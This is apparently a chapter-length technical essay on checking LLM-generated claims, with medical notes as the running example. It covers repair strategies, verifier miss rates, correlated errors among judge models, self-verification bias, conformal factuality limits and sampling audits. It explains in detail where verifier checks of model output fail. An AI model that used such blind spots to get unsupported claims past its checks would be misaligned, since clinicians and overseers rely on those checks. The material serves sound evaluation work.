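An organisation that wants to know what its own verifier misses has to look at claims that passed, and it can economise by concentrating on doubtful ones. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) took a pool of 300 claims, 11 of which a second model had disputed. An expert checked all 11 and a sample of 89 from the other 289. The estimated share of missed errors is

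p = (289/300) · p_r + (11/300) · p_d

where p_r and p_d are the shares the expert found in the random sample and among the disputed claims. Counting all 100 checked claims equally would have overstated the miss rate about threefold, because the disputed ones contained far more errors.

### Deleting, replacing or rewriting

Once a verifier has flagged a claim, the system can delete it, put source text in its place or have a model rewrite it. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared the three options in August 2026. A trained detector first flagged 916 of RAGTruth's 2,700 test answers, and a program split these into 7,926 claims. A Qwen-2.5-32B model then scored each claim by how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the source supported it:

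P(support) = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

A claim went to repair if this score was below 0.50. One such claim was "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supported the possible 15-year prison term but not the arrest date. Deletion removed both, while replacement and rewriting kept the prison term and dropped the date.

Three language models then judged the repaired answers. An answer counted as hallucinated if the judge marked any part of it.

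| | Deletion | Source text | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| **Fall in answers judged hallucinated, in percentage points** | | | |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 39.19 | 31.66 | 28.38 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26.09 | 22.27 | 20.85 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 4.26 | 2.84 | 1.53 |

All three judges' scores showed the least remaining fabrication after deletion and the most after rewriting, though in Llama's scores the difference between rewriting and source text could be chance. The size of the improvement varied greatly between judges. The gain from rewriting was 28.38 points in Qwen's scores and 1.53 in Gemma's.

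Neither figure is a good estimate. Gemma labelled 99% of the original answers as hallucinated and correctly labelled only 2.3% of those that annotators had marked as clean, so its labels could hardly change after repair. Qwen correctly labelled only 25.6% of the clean answers. It had also selected the claims to repair, so it would naturally tend to label answers as clean once those claims were removed. The scoring adds to the uncertainty because removing two of three fabricated claims earns no credit.

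The ranking is more reliable, but that does not make deletion the best choice. Deleting a whole answer would remove every fabrication in it, and the researchers did not measure whether the shorter answers were still complete or useful.

Rewriting keeps more of the answer but can introduce new fabrications. The study's program accepted a rewrite only if it introduced no number, date or name missing from the source and passed the verifier again. Of 1,686 proposed rewrites, 913 met these conditions. Rewriting can also make a correct claim wrong, which *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* includes in its category "correction harm".

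The verifier flagged many claims that needed no repair. Mulakkayala and colleagues could match 6,921 of the claims with human annotations, and the annotators had marked 1,206 of these as unsupported. The next table shows how the results depend on the threshold.

| Flag if P(support) is below | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Flagged claims that were unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 21% | 19% | 46% |
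| 0.50 | 14% | 27% | 40% |
| 0.90 | 9% | 39% | 33% |

A stricter threshold catches more fabricated claims but also flags more sound ones. At the study's threshold of 0.50, the system edited 83.5% of the answers that annotators had marked as clean. Some of those edits may have removed errors that the annotators missed, but there is no way to tell from the data how many.

Deleting a flagged claim from a record is usually safer than rewriting it, because readers may ask about an empty field but not about an invented entry. However, Park and colleagues' results suggest that unmarked deletions are easy to overlook, so it is better to show readers that something is missing, whatever the system then does with the claim.

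### Ten thousand claims a day

Whether a miss rate is acceptable depends on how many unsupported claims reach the verifier. Suppose a system produces 10,000 claims a day, of which 500 are unsupported, and its verifier has a 20% miss rate and a 5% false alarm rate.

The verifier misses 20% of the 500 unsupported claims, so 100 pass and 400 get flagged. It also flags 5% of the 9,500 supported claims, which is 475, and passes the other 9,025. Altogether 9,125 claims pass, of which 1.1% (100/9,125) are unsupported, down from 5% before the check. Fewer than half of the 875 flagged claims are unsupported.

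If a better model produces only 50 unsupported claims a day, the same verifier passes 10 and flags 40. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,950 supported claims, or about 498. The unsupported share of what passes drops to 0.11%, but more than nine in ten flags are false alarms.

In general, if f is the share of claims that are unsupported, m the miss rate and a the false alarm rate, then

unsupported share of what passes = f·m / (f·m + (1 − f)(1 − a))

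correct share of flags = f(1 − m) / (f(1 − m) + (1 − f)a)

The last column of the table applies the rates from Mulakkayala and colleagues' verifier, about 14.2% and 27.1%, to the first case. The claims it checked came from answers that a detector had already flagged, so the rates might differ on ordinary output.

| | 500 unsupported | 50 unsupported | 500 unsupported, rates from the repair study |
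|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims flagged | 400 | 40 | 429 |
| Supported claims flagged | 475 | 498 | 2,575 |
| Unsupported claims passed | 100 | 10 | 71 |
| Supported claims passed | 9,025 | 9,452 | 6,925 |
| Unsupported share of what passes | 1.1% | 0.11% | 1.0% |
| Correct share of flags | 46% | 7% | 14% |

Almost the same proportion of unsupported claims gets through in the first and last columns, but the repair study's verifier flags about 3,000 claims instead of 875. A team that looked only at the claims that passed would hardly notice the difference, but its reviewers would have more than three times as many flags to check.

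The flags also become less useful as the model improves. Deleting every flagged claim removes 475 sound claims along with 400 unsupported ones in the first case, and 498 along with 40 in the second. A verifier tuned for a weak model may therefore need a more lenient threshold after a model upgrade, which would raise its miss rate.

The second case assumes that the miss rate stays at 20%. It could well rise, because a better model may stop making obvious errors before subtle ones, which are harder to catch. At a miss rate of 40%, 20 of the 50 unsupported claims would pass each day instead of 10.

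## Why extra checks catch fewer errors than expected

A verifier with a 20% miss rate passes 100 of the 500 unsupported claims in the 10,000-claim example. A system could instead run three such verifiers and pass a claim only if all three accept it. If their errors are independent, the second misses 20 of those 100 claims and the third misses 4 of those 20, or 0.8% of the original 500 (0.2³).

Even when this arithmetic holds, adding verifiers can flag more supported claims. If each verifier independently flags 5% of the 9,500 supported claims, one verifier flags 475 and three together flag about 1,355. A majority vote flags only about 69, but it passes 52 of the unsupported claims instead of 4.

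Some probabilistic calculations in the research literature assume that verifiers vote independently, which real verifiers don't do. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), for example, makes this assumption when it works out how often a hallucination gets past a majority of judges.

### What reaches the second check

Some errors are harder to catch than others. In the note of the patient with the cough, almost any verifier would catch an invented operation, but most might miss "Takes ibuprofen regularly" because she did mention taking ibuprofen. The first check therefore removes mostly easy errors and leaves the hard ones for the second.

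Let α be the probability that a verifier misses a particular error, and suppose α varies between errors according to a Beta distribution. Beta distributions cover values between 0 and 1, and their shape depends on two parameters, a and b. With a = 0.5 and b = 2, the mean of α is 0.5/2.5, so a single check still misses 20% of errors overall. But α is below 5% for a third of the errors and above 50% for 12% of them.

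The share of errors that get past k checks is the average of αᵏ, which for a Beta distribution is

a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (a + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)

For three checks this gives (0.5/2.5)(1.5/3.5)(2.5/4.5) = 4.8%, or about 24 of the 500 claims. Each factor is one check's miss rate on the errors that reach it. The first check misses 20%, the second 43% and the third 56%, although all three are equally good.

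Some errors may also be invisible to every verifier. For example, if all three verifiers share a splitter that drops "worse since last winter" from the asthma claim, none of them can catch that fabrication. The last column of the table assumes that 10 of the 500 errors are invisible and that the other 490 follow the same Beta distribution.

| Number of checks | Unsupported claims that pass, if errors are independent | With Beta(0.5, 2) miss rates | With 10 invisible errors as well |
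|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 108 |
| 2 | 20 | 43 | 52 |
| 3 | 4 | 24 | 33 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | under 0.001 | 3 | 13 |

With the Beta distribution, it takes nine checks to do better than three independent ones. If some errors are invisible to every check, no number of checks gets below 10.

### The assumptions behind the formula

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) derives these results and shows how quickly assuming independence makes the predicted error rate too low as checks are added. In its main example, half the answers are wrong before checking, each check misses 30% of errors on average, and two verdicts on the same error have a correlation of 0.3. (For a Beta distribution this correlation is 1/(a + b + 1), which gives 0.29 in the earlier example.) After five checks, the independent model predicts that 0.24% of accepted answers are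 wrong, while the correlated model predicts 4.7%. After ten, the correlated model predicts 1.8%, about 3,000 times the independent prediction.

The model assumes that, for a given error, every check has the same miss rate α, and that the verdicts are independent once α is fixed. These assumptions fit repeated runs of one verifier, or closely related models, better than a mixture of different methods. The basic version also assumes that correct answers always pass. Han tested the method only on simulated data, so the study doesn't show how strongly real verifiers' errors correlate.

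In a second version, the checks can also reject correct answers, so adding more checks can do harm. In Han's example, where a check rejects a third of correct answers on average, the share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 50% to 79% after five checks, then falls to 62% after twenty. It falls because the remaining wrong answers are very hard to catch, while each check keeps rejecting correct ones.

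How soon extra checks start to do harm depends on the false alarm rate. Suppose the chance that a check misses an unsupported claim varies across claims as Beta(0.5, 2), and every check flags a fixed share of the supported claims that reach it. If that share is 5%, each check through the 38th raises the proportion of remaining claims that are supported. At 27%, the false alarm rate in Mulakkayala and colleagues' repair study, the sixth check lowers that proportion because it catches slightly less than 27% of the remaining unsupported claims.

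### Models that make the same mistakes

Language models share many of their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A verifier gives claims the same three labels. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would have been expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

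Kohli converts the overlap into a number of effective votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent judges. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so even a very large panel of similar judges would be worth fewer than three independent ones. The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

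Choosing models from different developers barely reduced the correlation, which averaged 0.39 between developers and 0.44 within them. Each of the three most strongly correlated pairs consisted of models from different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation.

Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings. Kohli took the majority label of 100 human annotators as correct, but at least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 pairs. Even on those 179, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges, so ambiguity explains only a small part of the overlap in their errors.

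Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate that their ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. They found stronger dependence among highly accurate frontier models, even those from different providers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. Replacing two weak verifiers with two strong ones may therefore reduce how often each one misses an error but increase the proportion of misses that they share.

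Voting can be less accurate than using one good model. On multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting does not identify which one.

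The Colombian test relied on what the models already knew, whereas a verifier in a clinic has the transcript. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, tested how much this matters by giving three small models the same false claims with and without a reference text. They made the claims by changing numbers or names in true statements, and counted the errors the models shared on claims that GPT-4o could detect as false. Without the reference, all three models accepted the same 15.9% of claims with false numbers, about three times as many as if their errors had been independent. With the reference, they never all accepted the same false claim.

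That test was easy because each reference directly contradicted its claim. When all three received the published abstract, the number of false scientific claims they all accepted fell from 10 to 0 out of 190, although their errors remained weakly correlated (0.11). Kohli's models also had the text they needed, but they still shared many errors on more ambiguous material. Claims such as "takes ibuprofen regularly" are arguably more like Kohli's sentence pairs than like claims with a changed number.

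### Models that check their own answers

When a model checks its own claim, the same weakness can cause both the error and the failure to catch it. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight models answer questions about medical images and then check the answers. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers.

Lenient checking alone could explain that figure, so the researchers had every model judge wrong answers from all six. The models judged each answer in a fresh context, without information about who had written it. After adjusting for lenient judges and for errors that are hard to catch, a model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. For example, a model that accepts 60% of comparable errors by others would accept 78% to 93% of its own.

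Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the problem again helped little. In 79.0% of cases, the model made the same error or one compatible with it.

The 71.0% figure is weak evidence about medical notes, because the models were small and reading a scan is harder for them than comparing two texts. The models' preference for their own errors is more likely to carry over. A model that read "some ibuprofen for a few days" as regular use when it wrote the note may well read it the same way when it checks the note, though this study didn't test that.

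Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared self-checking with checking by related and unrelated models. They studied 37 models on nine benchmarks, which covered mathematics, logic puzzles and multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge. Their main measure was

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

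If 50% of all answers are correct and 60% of the answers a checker accepts are correct, the checker's gain is 10 percentage points. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and usually largest when the checker came from a different model family. Checkers accepted more wrong answers the more their own solutions resembled those of the model they were checking.

Stronger models were better at checking answers from other model families but no better at improving their own. One reason may be that some of them already check their work while answering. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers, so another round of self-checking added little.

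None of the nine benchmarks supplied a source document. Checking helped most in mathematics and logic, where testing a solution is often easier than finding one, and least on factual questions, where the checker needs the same knowledge as the model that answered. A transcript supplies that knowledge, so checking a note against it may work better than the results on factual questions suggest.

### A second model in practice

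*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used newer models and a task closer to editing. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Two separate Claude reviews in fresh sessions found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%). One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 (56.7%).

Part of this gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. On the 29 pieces with a complete set of reviews, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. A weaker second model is less promising, since Gemini 2.5 Flash found fewer errors on its own than Claude did.

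The scoring may also favour the mixed pair. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors partly by comparing Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the first run were in English, so the program may have missed some valid findings. Nobody checked the matches by hand. Other combinations of runs gave lower totals, 44.7% to 56.7% for mixed pairs and 30.0% to 42.7% for Claude alone.

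Song's reviewers had to find problems anywhere in a piece, without a source to compare it with. A claim verifier has a narrower job. The study's small news fact-checking test, which used 12 articles from one source, is somewhat closer to that job. Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 86.0% of the errors, compared with 76.7% for GPT-5.4 alone, but the pair had six reviews and GPT-5.4 had three.

### Checks that add information

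Extra checks can be worthwhile even when their errors overlap. In the Beta example, 24 unsupported claims pass after two additional checks, instead of 100. Extra checks help more if they use different evidence or fail for different reasons.

Checks can detect errors much better when they use outside data. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) compares ways of detecting wrong answers to questions about scientists. Three methods that used the model's own uncertainty, including disagreement between repeated answers, reached an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing. MiniCheck, which received the scientists' full profiles, reached 0.81 in one version and 0.99 in another. Similarly, if a patient never mentioned their ibuprofen dose, a third reading of the transcript could not show whether the dose in a clinic's note is right, but a pharmacy's dispensing record could.

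However, outside data has to be good. When Zhou and Lin replaced the trusted references with the results of a simple keyword search, the share of false scientific claims accepted still fell from 21% to about 2%. But the share of true claims accepted also fell, from 60% to about 30%, because the search often failed to find the evidence.

Exact matching is useful because it does not depend on a language model's reading of the sentence. It performed poorly on its own in Răduță and colleagues' test, but a weak check can still be a good second check if it catches errors the first tends to miss.

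The evidence that reviewing in a new session helps is weaker. In Song's study, Claude's reviews scored an F1 of 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the session that had produced the work, a difference that could be due to chance. Repeating the review within the original session was significantly worse, at 21.7%. Starting a new session takes little effort, but the models in Jin and colleagues' study favoured their own errors even in new sessions.

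A more specific question may help more. When a second attempt disagreed with an accepted answer, Jin and colleagues turned the disagreement into a concrete question about the image, which a fresh run answered without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers but also rejected 12.1% of the correctly accepted ones. The equivalent for the cough patient's note would be to ask a model what dose of ibuprofen the transcript mentions, without showing it "400 mg".

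A different type of model can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and decision models, another kind of judge, tended to be wrong on the same cases, so combining them gained little. However, *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that passing uncertain cases between decision models improved accuracy. The benefit therefore has to be measured for each task.

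Running the extra check only when the first verifiers disagree is also risky. In Zhou and Lin's test on changed numbers, this policy still accepted 20% of the false claims, because every verifier had accepted them. A check against a trusted reference removed them all when it covered every claim that the majority had accepted.

### Measuring the overlap between two verifiers

Before relying on two verifiers, an organisation can measure how often both miss the same errors. To do this, it needs a set of unsupported claims that people have found in its own system's output. Han warns against using planted errors or another model's mistakes, because a verifier may catch those easily and still miss the errors that the organisation's model tends to make.

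Suppose two verifiers, A and B, check 200 such claims:

| | B catches the claim | B misses the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **A catches the claim** | 144 | 16 |
| **A misses the claim** | 16 | 24 |

Verifiers A and B each miss 40 of the 200 claims, or 20%. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about 8 claims (0.2 × 0.2 × 200), but they both miss 24. Zhou and Lin's measure of overlap divides the observed number by the expected one, which gives 3. The correlation between the two sets of misses is (0.12 − 0.04)/(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5. The most useful figure is B's miss rate as a second check, which is 60%, because B misses 24 of the 40 claims that A missed.

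The same calculation works for Song's reviewers, or for a verifier and a person. In Song's main comparison, Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses were independent, the expected number of shared misses would be 54. The actual number was 65, or 1.2 times as many.

The ratio can mislead an organisation that ignores the shared miss rate. Zhou and Lin's three models had a ratio of 3 on changed numbers and 18 on changed names, but the numbers were the bigger problem because 15.9% of the false ones got past all three models, compared with 3.1% of the false names.

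Overall agreement between the verifiers is even less informative, because most claims are supported and both verifiers pass them. In the 10,000-claim example, two independent verifiers would agree on about 89% of claims.

A small sample can also mislead. If two verifiers each miss 10 of 50 errors and their misses are independent, the expected number of shared misses is 2, but 4 or more would occur by chance about one time in ten. The measurement needs repeating when the kinds of error change. Zhou and Lin's judges rarely accepted claims that contradicted themselves, but they accepted 43% of false claims when those claims contained changed numbers instead.

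Finding the share of errors that no verifier can catch takes much more data. In Han's simulations, five verdicts per error were too few to distinguish errors that a verifier always missed from errors it missed 97% of the time, but fifty were enough. The distinction hardly matters for a system with three checks, because an error with a 97% miss rate gets past all three 91% of the time.

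## Statistical limits on how many unsupported claims pass

Developers often set a verifier's threshold by judgement, like the 0.50 in Mulakkayala and colleagues' repair study. They can instead use labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate below a stated limit. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) describe one such method, conformal factuality, in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. It adapts conformal prediction, a general technique for attaching error limits to any model's output.

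### Choosing a threshold from labelled outputs

The method needs a score for each claim, which can come from any verifier. The filter keeps claims that score above the threshold and deletes the rest. Suppose the note for the patient with the cough contains five claims:

| Claim | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Cough for three weeks | 0.95 | supported |
| Took ibuprofen | 0.90 | supported |
| Takes ibuprofen regularly | 0.72 | unsupported |
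| No fever | 0.65 | supported |
| No known allergies | 0.40 | unsupported |

The lowest safe threshold for this note is 0.72, because any lower threshold lets "Takes ibuprofen regularly" through. At 0.72, the filter also deletes the correct claim "No fever".

The clinic finds the lowest safe threshold in the same way for every note in a calibration set, a sample of notes whose claims people have labelled. It sorts these thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the one in position

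⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where n is the number of calibration notes, α is the error rate the clinic will tolerate, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 notes and α = 0.1, this is the 90th.

This works even though nobody knows the next note's lowest safe threshold. If the note comes from the same process as the other 99, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the first 90, and if it is, the clinic's threshold is high enough for it. (The formal condition, called exchangeability, is that shuffling the 100 notes would not change their joint probability.) The limit holds even if the scores are bad, although bad scores make the filter delete more.

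The guarantee is that a new note, once filtered, contains an unsupported claim with probability at most α, where the probability is taken over random draws of both the calibration notes and the new note from the same process.

With n labelled notes, Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem requires α to be at least 1/(n + 1), so a limit of 1% needs at least 99 notes and a limit of 0.1% needs at least 999. If α is smaller than that minimum, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, and the only safe choice is to delete everything.

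### What the limit applies to

The limit applies to whole notes rather than to single claims. If each filtered note had 29 claims and errors were independent, a limit of 10% of notes would correspond to about 0.36% of claims.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, but a clinic would label one set and use the resulting threshold for months. With 99 notes and α = 0.1, the long-run error rate of that threshold follows a Beta(10, 90) distribution if no two notes have the same threshold. The mean is 10%, but there is about a 6% chance that the clinic's actual rate is above 15%. With 999 notes, the spread would be about a third as wide. Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on 25 outputs at a time and found that the share of fully correct outputs varied with a standard deviation of about 9 points, though some of that variation must come from their equally small test sets.

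A more serious weakness is that an empty output always passes, since it contains no unsupported claims:

P(no unsupported claim) = P(empty) + P(not empty) × P(all claims supported | not empty)

A filter can therefore meet its target mainly by deleting whole answers. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tested filtering on systems that search up to three times per question. With GPT-4o-mini, a 95% target and questions from the Natural Questions dataset, 96.4% of outputs had no unsupported claim. But only 9.7% of outputs were non-empty, and only 72% of those were fully supported. Under the guarantee, about half of the non-empty answers could have contained an unsupported claim (0.05/0.097).

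### How much the filter removes

Mohri and Hashimoto's own results were more encouraging. They asked GPT-4, without retrieval, for 50 short biographies and labelled the claims themselves. To score a claim, they generated five more biographies of the same person and counted how many supported it. Filtering raised the share of biographies without a false claim from about 25% to about 80%, while keeping about half of the claims. On Natural Questions, filtering raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 points and removed about a quarter of the claims.

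Results with retrieval depend heavily on the question set. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) repeated their test with an agent that decides whether to search again, using GPT-6 Luna and an older Llama model. The table combines results from both papers.

| Model and question set | Target | Non-empty answers | Claims kept | Non-empty answers that were fully supported |
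|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 80% | 64.6% | 44.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 95% | 9.7% | 4.4% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 80% | 92.6% | 81.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 95% | 48.4% | 31.1% | 95.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 95% | 17.2% | 10.7% | 89.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 95% | 51.2% | 43.2% | 95.6% |

On TriviaQA, GPT-4o-mini's remaining answers were much more reliable under the stricter target. On Natural Questions, the stricter target removed most of the answers and the rest were hardly more reliable, so the scores there must have been poor at separating supported claims from unsupported ones.

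The scoring rule may explain this. Rehman and Yeh took it from Conformal-RAG, a 2025 method by Feng and colleagues. For each retrieved passage d, it multiplies two similarities and then takes the highest product:

score(claim) = max over d of sim(question, d) × sim(claim, d)

(In the agent's case, the first similarity uses whichever query found the passage.) The score measures resemblance, and an unsupported claim can closely resemble its source. For example, "Takes ibuprofen regularly" would probably score well against a transcript in which the patient only mentions ibuprofen.

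The samples were also very small. Each question set had 60 questions, which the researchers repeatedly split into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. With n = 30 and a 95% target, the formula selects the highest of the 30 thresholds. A single unsupported claim with an unusually high score could determine how much the filter deleted from every answer.

Better scores let a filter keep more claims at the same error limit. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) combined four scores and trained the combination to keep as many claims as possible. On medical questions with α = 0.1, the share of claims kept rose from 24% to 39%. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a small entailment model scored claims as well as or better than much larger language models.

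Cherian and colleagues also fixed the amount of content and let the guarantee vary. Their system aims to keep at least 70% of the claims in each answer and calculates the probability that the result contains no error. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee would have required deleting nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee allowed the system to keep almost all of it. The calculated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the observed rates well. This approach may suit a chat answer, where the reader sees the probability, but a 37% chance of at least one unsupported claim is hard to accept in a medical record.

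Deleting claims can also leave text that no longer reads well. Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 merge the remaining claims into new prose, but their guarantee covers that prose only if the merging neither adds nor removes anything. They suggest showing the separate claims alongside the new prose. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) avoids deletion by steering the model towards high-scoring answers. It reports more useful output than filtering at the same target, especially when claims depend on one another.

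### Patient groups and topics

A system can meet an overall limit and still have a much higher error rate in a small group. Suppose 90% of a clinic's notes are about adults and 10% are about children. If 8% of the adult notes and 28% of the child notes contain an unsupported claim after filtering, the overall rate is 10%, and the clinic meets a 10% limit.

Cherian and colleagues found such differences in 8,516 biographies written by GPT-3.5. They allowed up to three false claims per biography and grouped the subjects by how often people viewed their Wikipedia pages. With the original method, the error rate varied with the subject's popularity. Their method, which sets a different threshold for each group, met the target in every group. It kept more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones.

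*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) explains that an exact guarantee for every individual input is impossible with finite data without strong assumptions. Guarantees for groups of inputs are the practical substitute. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) extends them to overlapping groups, so a limit could hold for children, for patients with asthma and for children with asthma.

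The simplest version calibrates each group separately, which takes many more labels. A 5% limit needs at least 19 labelled notes from every group, and with exactly 19 the filter has to use the highest threshold among them. Notes from small groups will therefore often lose the most content.

Pooling different kinds of documents can mislead as much as pooling patients. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) tested language models on extracting medical facts from drug labels and radiology reports. The models were underconfident on the labels and overconfident on the reports, so a confidence threshold that works for drug labels could be far too lenient for radiology reports.

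### Changed conditions and wrong labels

The guarantee depends on new outputs resembling the calibration outputs. Chen and colleagues deliberately broke this condition by calibrating on claims from GPT-4 and then filtering claims from smaller open models. The share of fully correct outputs could then fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics.

They also replaced some of the true claims in the test outputs with plausible false ones, and reliability dropped sharply. Adding the same proportion of false claims to the calibration set brought reliability back to the target but left many more outputs empty. Adding too few did not bring it back to the target. A clinic would rarely know the right proportion in advance.

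*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models and found that changing the temperature or the numerical precision of the stored weights could invalidate the calibration, even though the questions stayed the same. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, used conformal prediction to select passages and concluded that the guarantee does not hold in general, because exchangeability depends on how the retriever works. A clinic should therefore recalibrate with newly labelled notes whenever it changes the model, its settings, the prompt or the retriever.

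The labels matter as much as the outputs, because the guarantee limits only what the labeller would call unsupported. Random labelling mistakes tend to make the filter stricter, because most claims are supported and so most mistakes mark a supported claim as unsupported. This can raise that output's lowest safe threshold. In *IntroConformal* (2026), a study of models that describe images, flipping 15% of the labels at random cut the error rate from 5.4% to below 0.1%, against a target of 10%. Labelling mistakes can also make a system answer far fewer questions. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), flipping 10% of the labels reduced the share of questions answered from 85% to under 9%.

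Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. If the labeller accepts "Takes ibuprofen regularly" whenever a patient mentions ibuprofen, the filter will learn to pass such claims, and the measured error rate will still look fine. Rehman and Yeh used the same model family to write the answers, split them into claims and label the claims. Jin and colleagues found that models often accept their own mistakes, so the true support rates may be lower than those in the table.

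### Auditing a random sample

An audit measures the error rate of current outputs directly, so it does not need them to resemble older ones. The clinic draws a random sample from the claims that passed its filter, and people check each sampled claim against its source.

If a share p of the passed claims is unsupported, the probability that n independently sampled claims are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability equals 0.05:

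p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Claims checked, all clean | 95% upper bound on the unsupported share | Unsupported claims that this would allow per 10,000 passed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Finding no unsupported claims in a sample of 300 shows only that the rate is probably no higher than about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, a sample of that size would still contain no unsupported claims about 5% of the time. Finding one unsupported claim among the 300 raises the upper bound to about 1.6%.

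The formula assumes that the sampled claims are independent, but errors often cluster. If the 300 claims come from only 10 notes, and each note is either entirely sound or entirely wrong, the clinic has effectively checked only 10 independent cases and the bound is 26%. Sampling one claim from each of 300 notes avoids this but under-represents claims from long notes, so the clinic must weight each sampled claim by the number of claims in its note.

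The bound also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they miss 20% of unsupported claims, finding none in a sample of 300 bounds the rate at about 1.2% instead of 1%. Even if they notice every error, the bound for claims about children is 18% if only 15 of the 300 claims concern children.

Repeated audits can also mislead if a vendor publishes only its best month. Suppose 1% of claims are actually unsupported and the vendor checks 300 new claims every month. Over a year, it has about a 45% chance of finding no unsupported claims in at least one month, and publishing only that month would make its system appear free of errors. Combining all 3,600 claims would give a much more accurate estimate.

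### Claims of a zero rate

A sample with no fabrications cannot show that a system never fabricates, because the upper confidence bound on the fabrication rate stays above zero however large the sample is. It is reasonable to report finding no fabrications in 300 randomly chosen claims, but not to conclude from this that the fabrication rate is zero.

The same applies to a verifier's miss rate. In Zhou and Lin's test with published abstracts, none of 190 false scientific claims got past all three models. The 95% upper bound on the models' joint miss rate is about 1.6%, and it applies only to claims like those in the test. At that rate, a system that produces 500 unsupported claims a day would let about 8 through daily.

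A zero hallucination rate is much easier to disprove than to prove. Magesh and colleagues found hallucinations in 17% of answers from the best-performing legal research tools, after vendors had promised "hallucination-free" citations. At that rate, 17 randomly chosen questions have about a 96% chance of exposing at least one hallucination. A test using ordinary questions might need a larger sample, since the researchers had chosen hard ones.

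A system's design can also guarantee that no unsupported claims pass, without relying on a sample. For example, Kalai and colleagues' fixed database of answers cannot invent an answer. Such guarantees cover less when a model writes freely. A program can block every number that is missing from the transcript, but it will let "ibuprofen 400 mg" through if the transcript gives 400 mg as the dose of another drug.

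## Invented claims in medical notes and agent memory

If an invented claim such as "takes ibuprofen regularly" gets past the verifier and the write gate, it becomes part of a record. The patient with the cough may never see it, so she may never get the chance to object.

### What changes when a claim is saved

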